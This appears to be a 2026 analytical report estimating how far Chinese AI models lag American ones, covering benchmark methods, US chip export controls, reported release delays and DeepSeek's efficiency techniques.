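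scaling01 considers this index a guide to everyday usefulness, not general ability. Agent tasks, in which a model carries out a multi-step job with software tools, and short coding problems make up 58 percent of its weight, and the index takes no account of how difficult each benchmark is. The ECI gives more credit for hard problems, and K3 did poorly on some of those. It was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. But the ECI figure was scaling01's own calculation from the few results available within days of the announcement, some of them Moonshot's. Its 90 percent range of 153.9 to 158.2 covers nearly four months of progress at the recent pace.

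The widest gap appeared in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). ExploitBench tests how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target machine, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 flaws. K3 also completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven.

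The gap in scores is harder to convert into months, but other results set rough limits. K3 did better than GLM-5.2, which CAISI had rated about equal to Opus 4.6, from early February. It did worse on ExploitBench than GPT-5.5, which came out in late April and had scored 41 percent in CAISI's July report. So K3's lag in hacking was probably around three to five months. The two reports gave GLM-5.2 scores 3 points apart on the same test, so comparing scores across them is imprecise. Still, the estimate suggests the wide gap in scores mostly reflects how fast American models had improved at hacking that spring. This lag is compatible with the ECI estimate, and the Artificial Analysis lag is the outlier.

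The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's uneven results, because Anthropic's safeguards block the answers that would teach a model advanced hacking.

### Percentage gaps and the claim that China has caught up

Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, responded to K3 with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes him as writing that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held, and that the gap was now "approaching a matter of weeks". That fits the Artificial Analysis result of 1.2 to 1.6 months (five to seven weeks), but not the ECI estimate or the hacking tests.

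Other claims that the gap has nearly closed use percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state-owned newspaper. In a similar series from Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, the gap averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026 and fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily reported a fall to about 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September.

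These percentage gaps are a poor measure of how many months one model trails another. On the ECI, GPT-5 scored 150.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, a 5 percent difference that took American developers eight and a half months to achieve. Percentages also depend on where a scale starts. On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 37 percent lower than GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce that gap to 20 percent without changing the predicted result of any task. A series like Bloomberg's can still show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, provided the tests stay the same and scores are not close to the maximum.

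The measured gap also depends heavily on the metric. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from SPAR, a mentorship programme for AI safety research, tracked 447 models and found gaps from 1.4 to 6.8 percent across three metrics.

The Stanford index also notes that American and Chinese models have swapped places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, though this depends on the ranking. On LMArena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, no Chinese model had taken and held first place by about July 2026, according to the State of AI Report, an annual industry survey.

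### Why different tests give different lags

Developers tend to publish results that flatter their models. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, whereas CAISI found a gap of eight months. Of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3, 24 tested vision or agent tasks. None of the 35 tested hacking, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics tests among them. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks but beat Fable 5 on only 12.

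American developers, like Chinese ones, tend to report higher benchmark scores than independent evaluators find. SPAR compared 194 developer-reported results with independent results for the same model and benchmark, and the developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average. The difference between American and Chinese companies in this excess was not statistically significant. Discounting only the Chinese claims would therefore exaggerate the gap between American and Chinese models.

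A model can also score well because its training data included the benchmark questions, which researchers call contamination. This often happens, either by accident or because a developer wants a better score. A developer can also tune a model to the style of well-known tests without copying any questions. Clark suspects that K3's developers did something like this, because the model seemed brittle outside the standard benchmarks.

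Private tests prevent contamination, and they account for much of the gap that CAISI found. PortBench is private, and only a few outside organisations may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 questions that CAISI used. V4 Pro trailed by more than 30 points on each test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

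Contamination can't explain all of these results, though. CAISI's hacking challenges are public, and V4 Pro still did badly on them. K3 came second in the world on a private test of office work described in Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026), with 1543 points to Fable 5's 1574. How good a model is at particular kinds of work seems to matter at least as much as leaked questions.

Because PortBench is private, outsiders can't check whether its tasks are typical of programming work, whether its marking is fair, or whether its design happens to favour American models. CAISI has promised a fuller description, which would help answer some of these questions.

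Several of the public tests have also become too easy. On SMT 2025, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models CAISI has tested, scored 95 percent, below both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. A test can't rank recent models if almost all of them score above 95 percent. Item response theory works better here than a simple average because such a test barely affects the estimated difference between strong models. But the estimate then depends heavily on the few remaining hard tests, which in CAISI's case include two it built itself, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

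Results also depend on the token budget, because models often do better on long tasks when they can use more tokens. CAISI gave every model one million weighted tokens for PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. Tokens that the model writes count in full, and tokens that it reads count for much less. CAISI thinks these budgets are one reason its SWE-Bench Verified scores are lower than other testers'. A budget in dollars might have helped DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests. Prompts also affect scores. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

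Public comparisons date a model from its release, which may be long after the developer finished it. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. scaling01 argues that American companies hold models back for longer, partly because they do more safety testing, and guesses that this makes the true lag about a month longer than the lag measured from release dates. Chinese companies also have finished models that they haven't released, so the error in the measured lag is the difference between the two countries' delays, which nobody outside the companies knows.

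### CAISI's position in the Commerce Department

CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, which writes and enforces the chip controls. In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek's models as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear "that American AI dominates". CAISI's official tasks include assessing the capabilities of "adversary AI systems". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda and points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly steady one.

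It isn't obvious which result the department would prefer, since a wide gap supports the claim that its policy works and a narrow one supports asking for stricter rules. CAISI also took some precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, ran the model on its own servers, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it had set the model up correctly. Two months later, it reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2. Its estimate of an eight-month lag for V4 Pro is also close to the long-run average of seven months from Epoch AI, a private institute that uses mostly different tests.

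The more plausible worry is that CAISI puts too much emphasis on hacking, where Chinese models are weakest, by giving it the same weight as mathematics or science. A security agency has good reasons to test hacking, but someone who cared mainly about office work would choose other tests and find a smaller gap.

### Lags for the models of late 2026

Nobody appears to have published an estimate, in months, of the lag for the models released in November 2026. The latest figure for the gap is Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent, from early October. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months, but did not describe a measurement.

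Estimates of the lag become outdated quickly because researchers usually measure it on the day a Chinese model comes out, when it is shortest. American models had reached K3's estimated ECI score by February or March 2026, so if no Chinese developer had improved on K3 since July, the lag would have grown to nine to ten months by the end of November. Bloomberg's figures suggest that some have, which would make the present lag shorter by an unknown amount.

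Six months is a reasonable estimate of how far Chinese models generally lagged American ones in the first half of 2026, with a likely range of four to eight months. The estimate is based more on the ECI and CAISI results than on the Artificial Analysis index, because ECI and CAISI adjust for the difficulty of the tests. The lag varied a lot by subject. Chinese models were nearly level in school competition mathematics, and K3 was close to the leader on one test of office work, but K3 was at least seven months behind on the much harder problems of FrontierMath.

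### No measurements from before the controls

None of these series can show whether the lag changed when the controls began in October 2022, because an ordinary before-and-after comparison needs several measurements from before the change and these series have none. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries and AISI's tracking of hacking ability both start in 2023. CAISI fits its trend lines only to models from late 2024 onwards, starting with OpenAI's o1.

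Recollections of the gap are a poor substitute for measurements. Zhang also told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough. Used as a baseline, that estimate would imply that the lag shrank dramatically under the controls. But Epoch AI has found no lag longer than 14 months since 2023, and much of the period before the breakthrough came after the controls began in October 2022.

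Researchers could try to extend the series backwards. Z.ai has released language models since March 2021, and some early models from other Chinese developers may still be available to test. But models from 2021 would fail nearly everything on today's benchmarks, so researchers would have to use older, easier tests and link those to the modern scale through models tested on both. Even then, a few models from one or two companies would be an unreliable baseline.

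Changes in the lag since 2023 offer a weaker test. In theory, the lag should grow if Chinese developers' chip shortage keeps getting worse. Epoch AI's figure for open models rose from three months to four, AISI's for hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, and CAISI's fell from about eight months to about six, though its tests changed. These changes are small and in different directions, so they give no sign of a rapidly growing delay up to mid-2026, but they can't rule out a constant one. If the controls had set Chinese developers back by four months in early 2023 and kept them there, every chart that starts in 2023 would look the same as if the controls had done nothing.

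## Release dates and what developers say about delays

Researchers can't detect a constant delay from the national lag. A single company's release schedule can be more informative, because an unusually long gap between models may coincide with the loss of its chips. Developers also sometimes say why a model is late.

The simplest measure compares the time between a company's flagship models with its past pace, which serves as an estimate of its pace without export controls. The result depends on which models count as flagships. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2 Thinking in November, K2.5 in January 2026, K2.6 in April and K3 in July. Its usual interval was 12 months if only whole version numbers count, six if K2.5 counts too, and three if every model counts.

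Comparing planned dates with actual ones avoids this problem, and a company's plan shows more directly what it expected to achieve. But the public usually learns of these plans from unnamed employees, and reporters are more likely to write about missed deadlines than ones companies met. Software projects also run late for many reasons.

The remaining measure is how long a developer takes to match a named American model, so a company can't appear to be on time by releasing a weak one. OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek reported similar results for R1 four months later. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek took about eight months to match GPT-5, and Z.ai took six to match GPT-5.2. These figures can't be treated as a trend because DeepSeek made the R1 comparison itself, while CAISI made the other two.

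### Releases around the rule changes

The table lists selected major releases by four Chinese developers up to the remote-access rule of November 2026.

| Period | Change at the start | DeepSeek | Moonshot | Z.ai | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022–Nov 2023 | First controls | Coder (Nov 2023) | Kimi chatbot (Oct 2023) | ChatGLM (Mar 2023) | Tongyi Qianwen (Apr 2023) |
| Nov 2023–Apr 2025 | H800 restricted | V2 (May 2024), V3 (Dec 2024), R1 (Jan 2025) | Kimi k1.5 (Jan 2025) | GLM-4 (Jan 2024), GLM-4-Plus (Aug 2024) | Qwen2 (Jun 2024), Qwen2.5 (Sep 2024) |
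| Apr 2025–Jan 2026 | H20 restricted | V3.2 (Dec 2025) | K2 (Jul 2025) | GLM-4.5 (Jul 2025) | Qwen3 (Apr 2025), Qwen3-Max (Sep 2025) |
| Jan–Nov 2026 | H200 licences possible | V4 (Apr 2026) | K2.5 (Jan 2026), K3 (Jul 2026) | GLM-5 (Feb 2026), GLM-5.2 (Jun 2026) | Qwen3.5 (Feb 2026) |

DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, so neither has a release schedule from before the controls. The longest gap is the 16 months between DeepSeek's V3 and V4. V3 had come out less than eight months after V2. Between V3 and V4, DeepSeek built both R1 and V3.2 on the V3 base.

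No company visibly stopped releasing models after a rule took effect. This is only weak evidence that the rules did no harm, because chips already installed keep running and a developer short of chips can keep to its schedule by training a smaller model. The table would not show whether these models were a little worse than their developers wanted.

### The delays reported in November 2026

The most detailed reports of delay came in the ten days after the Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on November 16, 2026. Most are about what companies expect to happen.

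| Company | What had happened by late November | What was expected | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 had missed its November target | Release at year-end, or in early 2027 or later because of the rule | Unnamed people |
| Moonshot | Defences against distillation had slowed its work | Kimi K4 around mid-2027 if it loses all overseas computing | Unnamed people |
| Tencent | It had left some prepaid computing contracts | A longer wait for its next model | Martin Lau, president |
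| Alibaba | AI cloud revenue was still growing by 53 percent a year | Cloud growth of 30 to 45 percent | Eddie Wu, chief executive |

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It had not released the model by November 26, according to two anonymous sources in the Reuters story that The Business Times carried. One of them said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

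The rule almost certainly didn't cause the missed November date, because it had been in force for only a week and data centres already serving Chinese customers were still in their grace period. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) nonetheless attributes Z.ai's delay to the latest restrictions, in a summary of a television programme. Older controls could still have contributed, but neither of Reuters' sources said so.

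On November 23 Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, using a 750-billion-parameter model it already had as the base. The company credits changes to the architecture for making GLM-5.4 as capable, by its own account, as models of two to three trillion parameters. Anyone who measured only the intervals between releases would have missed the delay to the larger model, because Z.ai still released a new model in November, as planned.

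Moonshot's delay is still hypothetical. The company expects the gap between major releases to grow from its usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, which would move Kimi K4 from about January 2027 to the middle of that year. Constantin (2026) explains in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that the company is especially exposed because it trains on rented chips abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), an article from the German AI news site KIberblick, cites a report from The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3.

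The rule allows licences and small-scale renting, so a complete loss of access is the worst case. Moonshot is trying harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. At Moonshot's usual pace, K4 wouldn't be due until January, so it can't be late yet.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on a November 18 earnings call that Chinese companies now had less access to advanced computing, whether they rented it or built it overseas. He said this would hurt training and might delay the release of Tencent's next model, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Ganglani (2026) reports in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* that Lau called the restrictions "unfortunate".

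Tencent had been releasing a major version of its Hunyuan model about every two months in 2026, according to *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网). Hy4 and a cheaper variant came out in mid-November, so at that pace the next major version would have been due around January. Lau did not give a new date or say how much longer the wait would be. EconoTimes reported that the model would be delayed, which is firmer than what Lau said.

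Alibaba's warning was about its cloud business, which rents out computing power and runs AI models for customers. Its AI cloud and computing revenue rose by 53 percent in the third quarter, but Wu said the growth target might fall to between 30 and 45 percent after the rule, according to ifeng's *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026). Alibaba may also lower its goal of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032, according to the business magazine Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). Slower cloud growth would mean less AI in use, but it would not necessarily make Alibaba's best model worse or delay its release.

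Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips designed by its subsidiary T-Head. Wu expects the pace of new models to become "more controllable" as capacity expands in 2027 and 2028, according to *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Wu did not say how long the training would take or how long it would have taken on Nvidia's chips, which would be the most useful comparison for estimating a delay.

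Lau and Wu made their statements on the record but gave no release dates for their models. KIberblick notes that the dates for GLM-5.5 and K4 come from unnamed insiders. Many outlets repeated these dates, but they were mostly relaying Reuters and The Information, so the wide coverage adds little evidence.

### DeepSeek V4 and its chips

DeepSeek is a better example of a delay that has already happened. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had postponed R2, the expected successor to R1, after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's hardware. Persistent technical problems then forced the company to return to Nvidia chips for training and keep Huawei's for inference, and were the main reason R2 missed a planned launch in May.

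DeepSeek never released a model called R2. The Information reported in January 2026 that V4 would come out around mid-February, but DeepSeek released it in April. If the report was right, V4 was about two months late. The longer gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, is a delay only if V4 replaced R2, and DeepSeek may have changed its plans for other reasons.

DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Chinese chips from the start. Kumar and Sahu say in *From Chips to LLMs* that DeepSeek's engineers worked with Huawei's before the launch, and that eight Chinese chipmakers adapted their products to V4 on the day of its release. This work could have delayed the release, but most of it would not need to be repeated, because later models could reuse much of the software.

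Outsiders disagree about which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Kumar and Sahu describe a mix of Nvidia H800s and Huawei Ascend 910Cs, but a senior American official told Reuters anonymously in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. If the official was right, DeepSeek had some of the best hardware available, so a shortage of good chips is a less plausible explanation for the delay, though the company may have had too few of them.

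The R2 episode is probably the strongest reported case of a chip problem delaying a particular model, but the controls were only part of the cause. They made Nvidia's chips scarce, while Chinese officials reportedly pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei. Without the controls, DeepSeek would have had less reason to try Huawei's chips, but Beijing might still have asked it to.

### What developers said earlier

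Chinese developers had complained about chips long before November 2026. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese tech outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that, in ChinaTalk's translation, "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek was still little known abroad and had no delayed model to explain, which makes the remark more credible than a later one might be. We can't infer from it how much sooner DeepSeek could have released a model without the bans.

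DeepSeek was more specific in its December 2025 technical report for V3.2. It admitted that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because of "fewer total training FLOPs", and said it planned to fix this by using more compute for pretraining. DeepSeek couldn't know how much compute its American rivals had used, but outside estimates support its claim that they used more. DeepSeek did use more compute to pretrain V4 but, according to Kumar and Sahu, acknowledged that V4 still trailed the leading closed models in broad knowledge.

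In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of Alibaba's computing capacity. "We are stretched thin," he said, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research on its next generation of models. His account fits the evidence that American companies spend far more on computing for research. But Alibaba could have served fewer customers and given its researchers more chips.

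Some executives described shortages, but in May 2025, a month after Washington restricted the H20, Lau told investors that Tencent had a "pretty strong stockpile" of chips, enough to train several more generations of models. This is consistent with Lau's warning in November 2026, because a stockpile becomes less adequate as models grow, and Tencent had also come to depend on overseas computing. Lau's statement to investors suggests that the H20 restriction did not immediately delay Tencent's training, or that Lau did not want investors to think it had.

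### How far to trust these statements

A company with disappointing results has a reason to blame US export controls. Tencent's operating profit fell by 6 percent in the quarter Lau was discussing, and its revenue of 207.3 billion yuan was below the 210.2 billion the market expected, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a Chinese commentator's notes on the call. If the next Hunyuan model is late or weak, Tencent could conveniently blame the chip rule.

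Tencent was willing to pay for computing. Its capital spending rose more than sixfold from a year earlier, to 81.4 billion yuan, and it went from net cash to net debt within three months. A lack of money is therefore unlikely to have slowed its training. But Tencent also began selling computing to other companies, and renting out GPUs helped raise its cloud growth from 21 to 35 percent. Some of those chips may be unsuitable for training large models. If they are suitable, Tencent could use them for Hunyuan instead, and part of any delay would be its own choice.

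Companies also have reasons to play down a shortage. Customers want to know that a service will have enough capacity, and Beijing wants domestic chips to succeed. Wu lowered expectations for Alibaba's cloud business, but on the same call he said "Domestic computing power is developing faster than we expected", according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). Lau likewise predicted that all Chinese developers would eventually rely on domestic chips. When executives admit to a problem despite these pressures, they are somewhat credible, especially if the admission may lower the share price.

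A company that has smuggled chips can't safely describe its hardware, so it may understate its computing power or leave the most important chips out of its account of how it trained a model. DeepSeek's public statements about its hardware are therefore harder to rely on than its statements about its models' weaknesses, which outsiders can test.

The biggest problem with interpreting the November reports is that Chinese developers had two setbacks at about the same time. In September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. The remote-access rule followed. Reuters' sources blame the safeguards against copying for the slowdown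 so far and expect the rule to cause further delays.

The chip controls and the safeguards against distillation also interact. Distillation reduces the compute a follower needs, so a company short of chips loses more when it can no longer distil. If Z.ai could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, better safeguards might have delayed it less. Some of the delay that insiders attribute to the safeguards could be an indirect effect of the chip controls, but the sources give no basis for estimating how much.

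The forecasts are specific enough to check. If Moonshot releases K4 around January 2027, either its fears were exaggerated or it found other chips. A release in mid-2027 would fit the forecast but would not show that the chip rule caused the delay, because the safeguards would have been in place throughout. Records of how many chips Moonshot lost and when its training slowed or stopped would be much better evidence than the release date.

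### Why American dates are a poor clock

American developers have also had delays, which distort any lag measured from an American release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). The models returned 19 days after the order, on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

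An analyst can measure a lag from the date a model first appears, the date it returns after a withdrawal, or the date everyone can use it. A difference of 19 days hardly matters for a lag of six months, but it is a large share of the lag for Kimi K3, which was only five to seven weeks behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 came out 15 days after Anthropic's models returned.

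OpenAI's schedule slipped that autumn too. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI therefore had a model of GPT-6.1's ability by September, but public records of release dates don't include it. Judged by release dates, a Chinese model that reaches the same level will seem at least a month closer to the frontier than it is.

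OpenAI's delay also suggests that delays like this are common. According to Kumar and Sahu, Meta had over 1.3 million GPUs by the end of 2025. It postponed its largest Llama 4 model that year because, the Wall Street Journal reported, engineers were struggling to improve it. If Z.ai releases GLM-5.5 at the end of December, it will be about a month late, roughly as long as OpenAI's customers waited for a replacement for GPT-6.1.

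## Whether scarcity made developers more efficient

A developer short of chips can still release a strong model on time if it needs less computing than its rivals. Critics of the controls argue that Chinese developers learned to do this because of the shortage. Chinese models have become far more efficient since 2022, but so have American ones, and most of the methods either predate the controls or save resources that every developer is short of. The controls probably prompted DeepSeek's work on coping with slow connections between chips, but that work accounts for only a small part of the efficiency gains.

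### Two ways to measure efficiency

One way to measure efficiency is to fix a level of capability and see how much training compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. Two models rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers also have to estimate how much a given increase in compute raises the score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), use this formula:

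*C* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

In the equation *C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*, *C* is capability, *F* is training FLOP, *k* is the gain from extra compute, and *b* covers everything else, mainly the quality of the algorithms and data. Models in the same generation of Meta's Llama share methods and data, so comparing models of different sizes within a generation gives an estimate of *k*. The average across three generations was 0.168. Among the best models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

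That figure depends heavily on the Llama generation. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold improvement a year and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Other estimates vary almost as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites two- to sixfold a year, while *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds only 1.6-fold when data and model size stay fixed.

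The alternative is to compare a model's capability with what its compute predicts. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and predicted each model's log-odds of a correct answer from its compute, release period and developer. Tenfold more compute raised the log-odds by 0.789. A developer whose models beat the prediction by 0.789 therefore does as well as if it had ten times the compute, and in general:

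efficiency factor = 10^(developer's effect / 0.789)

### How Chinese and American developers compare

The factors below are relative to a group of small developers. The ranges are based on the published standard errors and leave out uncertainty in the effect of compute, so the true ranges are wider.

| Developer | Country | Efficiency factor | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US | 62 | 41–92 |
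| Microsoft | US | 61 | 37–99 |
| 01.AI | China | 23 | 9–57 |
| OpenAI | US | 10 | 0.2–550 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7 | 2–22 |
| Google | US | 6 | 2–19 |
| Meta | US | 5 | 1–23 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3 | 0.6–8 |

Nvidia and Microsoft rank at the top on this measure, which we would not expect if scarcity made developers efficient. Nvidia designs the chips that other developers are short of. Mertens and colleagues find weak signs that developers of smaller models score better, which may explain some of the ranking. But the ranking gives no evidence that Chinese developers as a group got more from their compute.

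The study excludes reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1, and its compute figures for closed American models are mostly guesses. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. If the GPT-4.5 figure is too high, OpenAI is more efficient than the table suggests.

Newer models can be compared using Epoch AI's compute estimates and ECI scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which define the ECI scale, are 20 points apart on it and 0.84 apart in Ho and colleagues' units. With their average *k*, tenfold more compute adds about 9 ECI points. The last column uses this rate to estimate what each model would have scored with 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

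| Model | Release | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI score and error range | Score at equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Jan 2025 | 4.0 | 139.3 (136.9–141.2) | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | Feb 2025 | 33 | 141.6 (139.0–143.7) | 133 |
| Qwen3 Thinking (China) | Jul 2025 | 4.8 | 145.3 (141.9–148.4) | 145 |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | Aug 2025 | 4.9 | 139.6 (135.2–143.1) | 139 |
| GPT-5 (US) | Aug 2025 | 66 | 150.0 (fixed) | 139 |
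| DeepSeek-V3.1 (China) | Aug 2025 | 3.6 | 138.5 (135.1–143.0) | 139 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | Nov 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 (142.8–147.0) | 145 |

The fairest comparison is between OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1, which were released in the same month and have compute figures Epoch AI is confident about. Adjusted for compute, their scores are equal. Qwen3 Thinking, released a few weeks earlier, scores about 6 points higher at equal compute. That is equivalent to a fourfold reduction in compute, although its error range overlaps slightly with that of gpt-oss-120b. R1's advantage over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about as large, but Claude's compute figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. GPT-5's could be wrong by a factor of 31, enough to move its adjusted score by 14 points either way.

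Some Chinese models may have needed about a quarter as much compute as comparable American models, while others may have needed at least as much. No Chinese models from before the controls have ECI scores, so we don't know whether any such advantage has grown since October 2022.

### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek's engineers explain V3's design in unusual detail in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), connecting each of the main changes to a hardware limit.

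**Mixture of experts** reduces the arithmetic needed per token. Most of V3's layers each contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts. For each token, these layers use eight of the experts plus one more that all tokens share. Training V3 takes about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. But the experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send each other a lot of data.

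DeepSeek's **multi-head latent attention** reduces the memory a model uses when generating text. To produce each new token, a model's attention mechanism uses numbers computed from every earlier token. The chip stores these numbers in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them, and reads them all back for each new token. The cache grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek's method stores only a compressed version. V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of 52, on chips that typically hold 80.

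Training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones halves the memory the numbers occupy and lets the chip do more operations per second, but rounding errors can accumulate and spoil the training. DeepSeek gave each small block of numbers its own scaling factor, so that one very large value would not wipe out the detail in all the others, and added up the results at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss of accuracy stayed below 0.25 percent.

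The remaining changes deal with **communication between chips**. The H800's links to other chips in its server are less than half as fast as the H100's, and DeepSeek responded in several ways:

1. It avoided splitting single multiplications across chips during training, because that requires constant exchange.
2. It wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip compute on one batch of data while it sends or receives another.
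3. It put the experts in eight groups, one per server, and allowed each token to visit at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server, and the faster links inside the server then pass it on.
4. It gave every server eight fast network cards to make up for some of the lost speed.

These methods also used memory and processing capacity. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters in memory, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that a later simplification removed the need for the second copy. During training, up to 20 of the processing units on each H800 handled communication instead of the model's computations.

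The controls limited the H800 itself only by slowing the links between chips inside a server. Its arithmetic and memory are as fast as the H100's, so American developers had just as much reason to save memory or use numbers with fewer bits. But DeepSeek was also short of chips. Zhao and colleagues write that their network could have connected 16,384 GPUs and that "policy and regulatory constraints" held it to just over two thousand. A company short of chips gains more from any saving, including those that would help every developer.

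### DeepSeek V4 and the other models of 2026

DeepSeek went further with V4 by merging the memory entries of neighbouring tokens, whereas its earlier models stored one compressed entry for each token. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and then look up only the most relevant entries. Others merge many more tokens and read all the resulting entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the memory that V3.2 needed for a text of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a smaller model from September that stores this memory in 4-bit numbers. The smaller model uses 8 billion parameters per token to read a prompt and 16 billion to write the answer.

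V4 also depends less on fast links. DeepSeek divided the experts into waves, so that a chip computes one wave while the data for the next is in transit. The model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast this way as it did with strong conventional software, on both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links add little. If so, the H800's slower links would matter much less for a model like V4.

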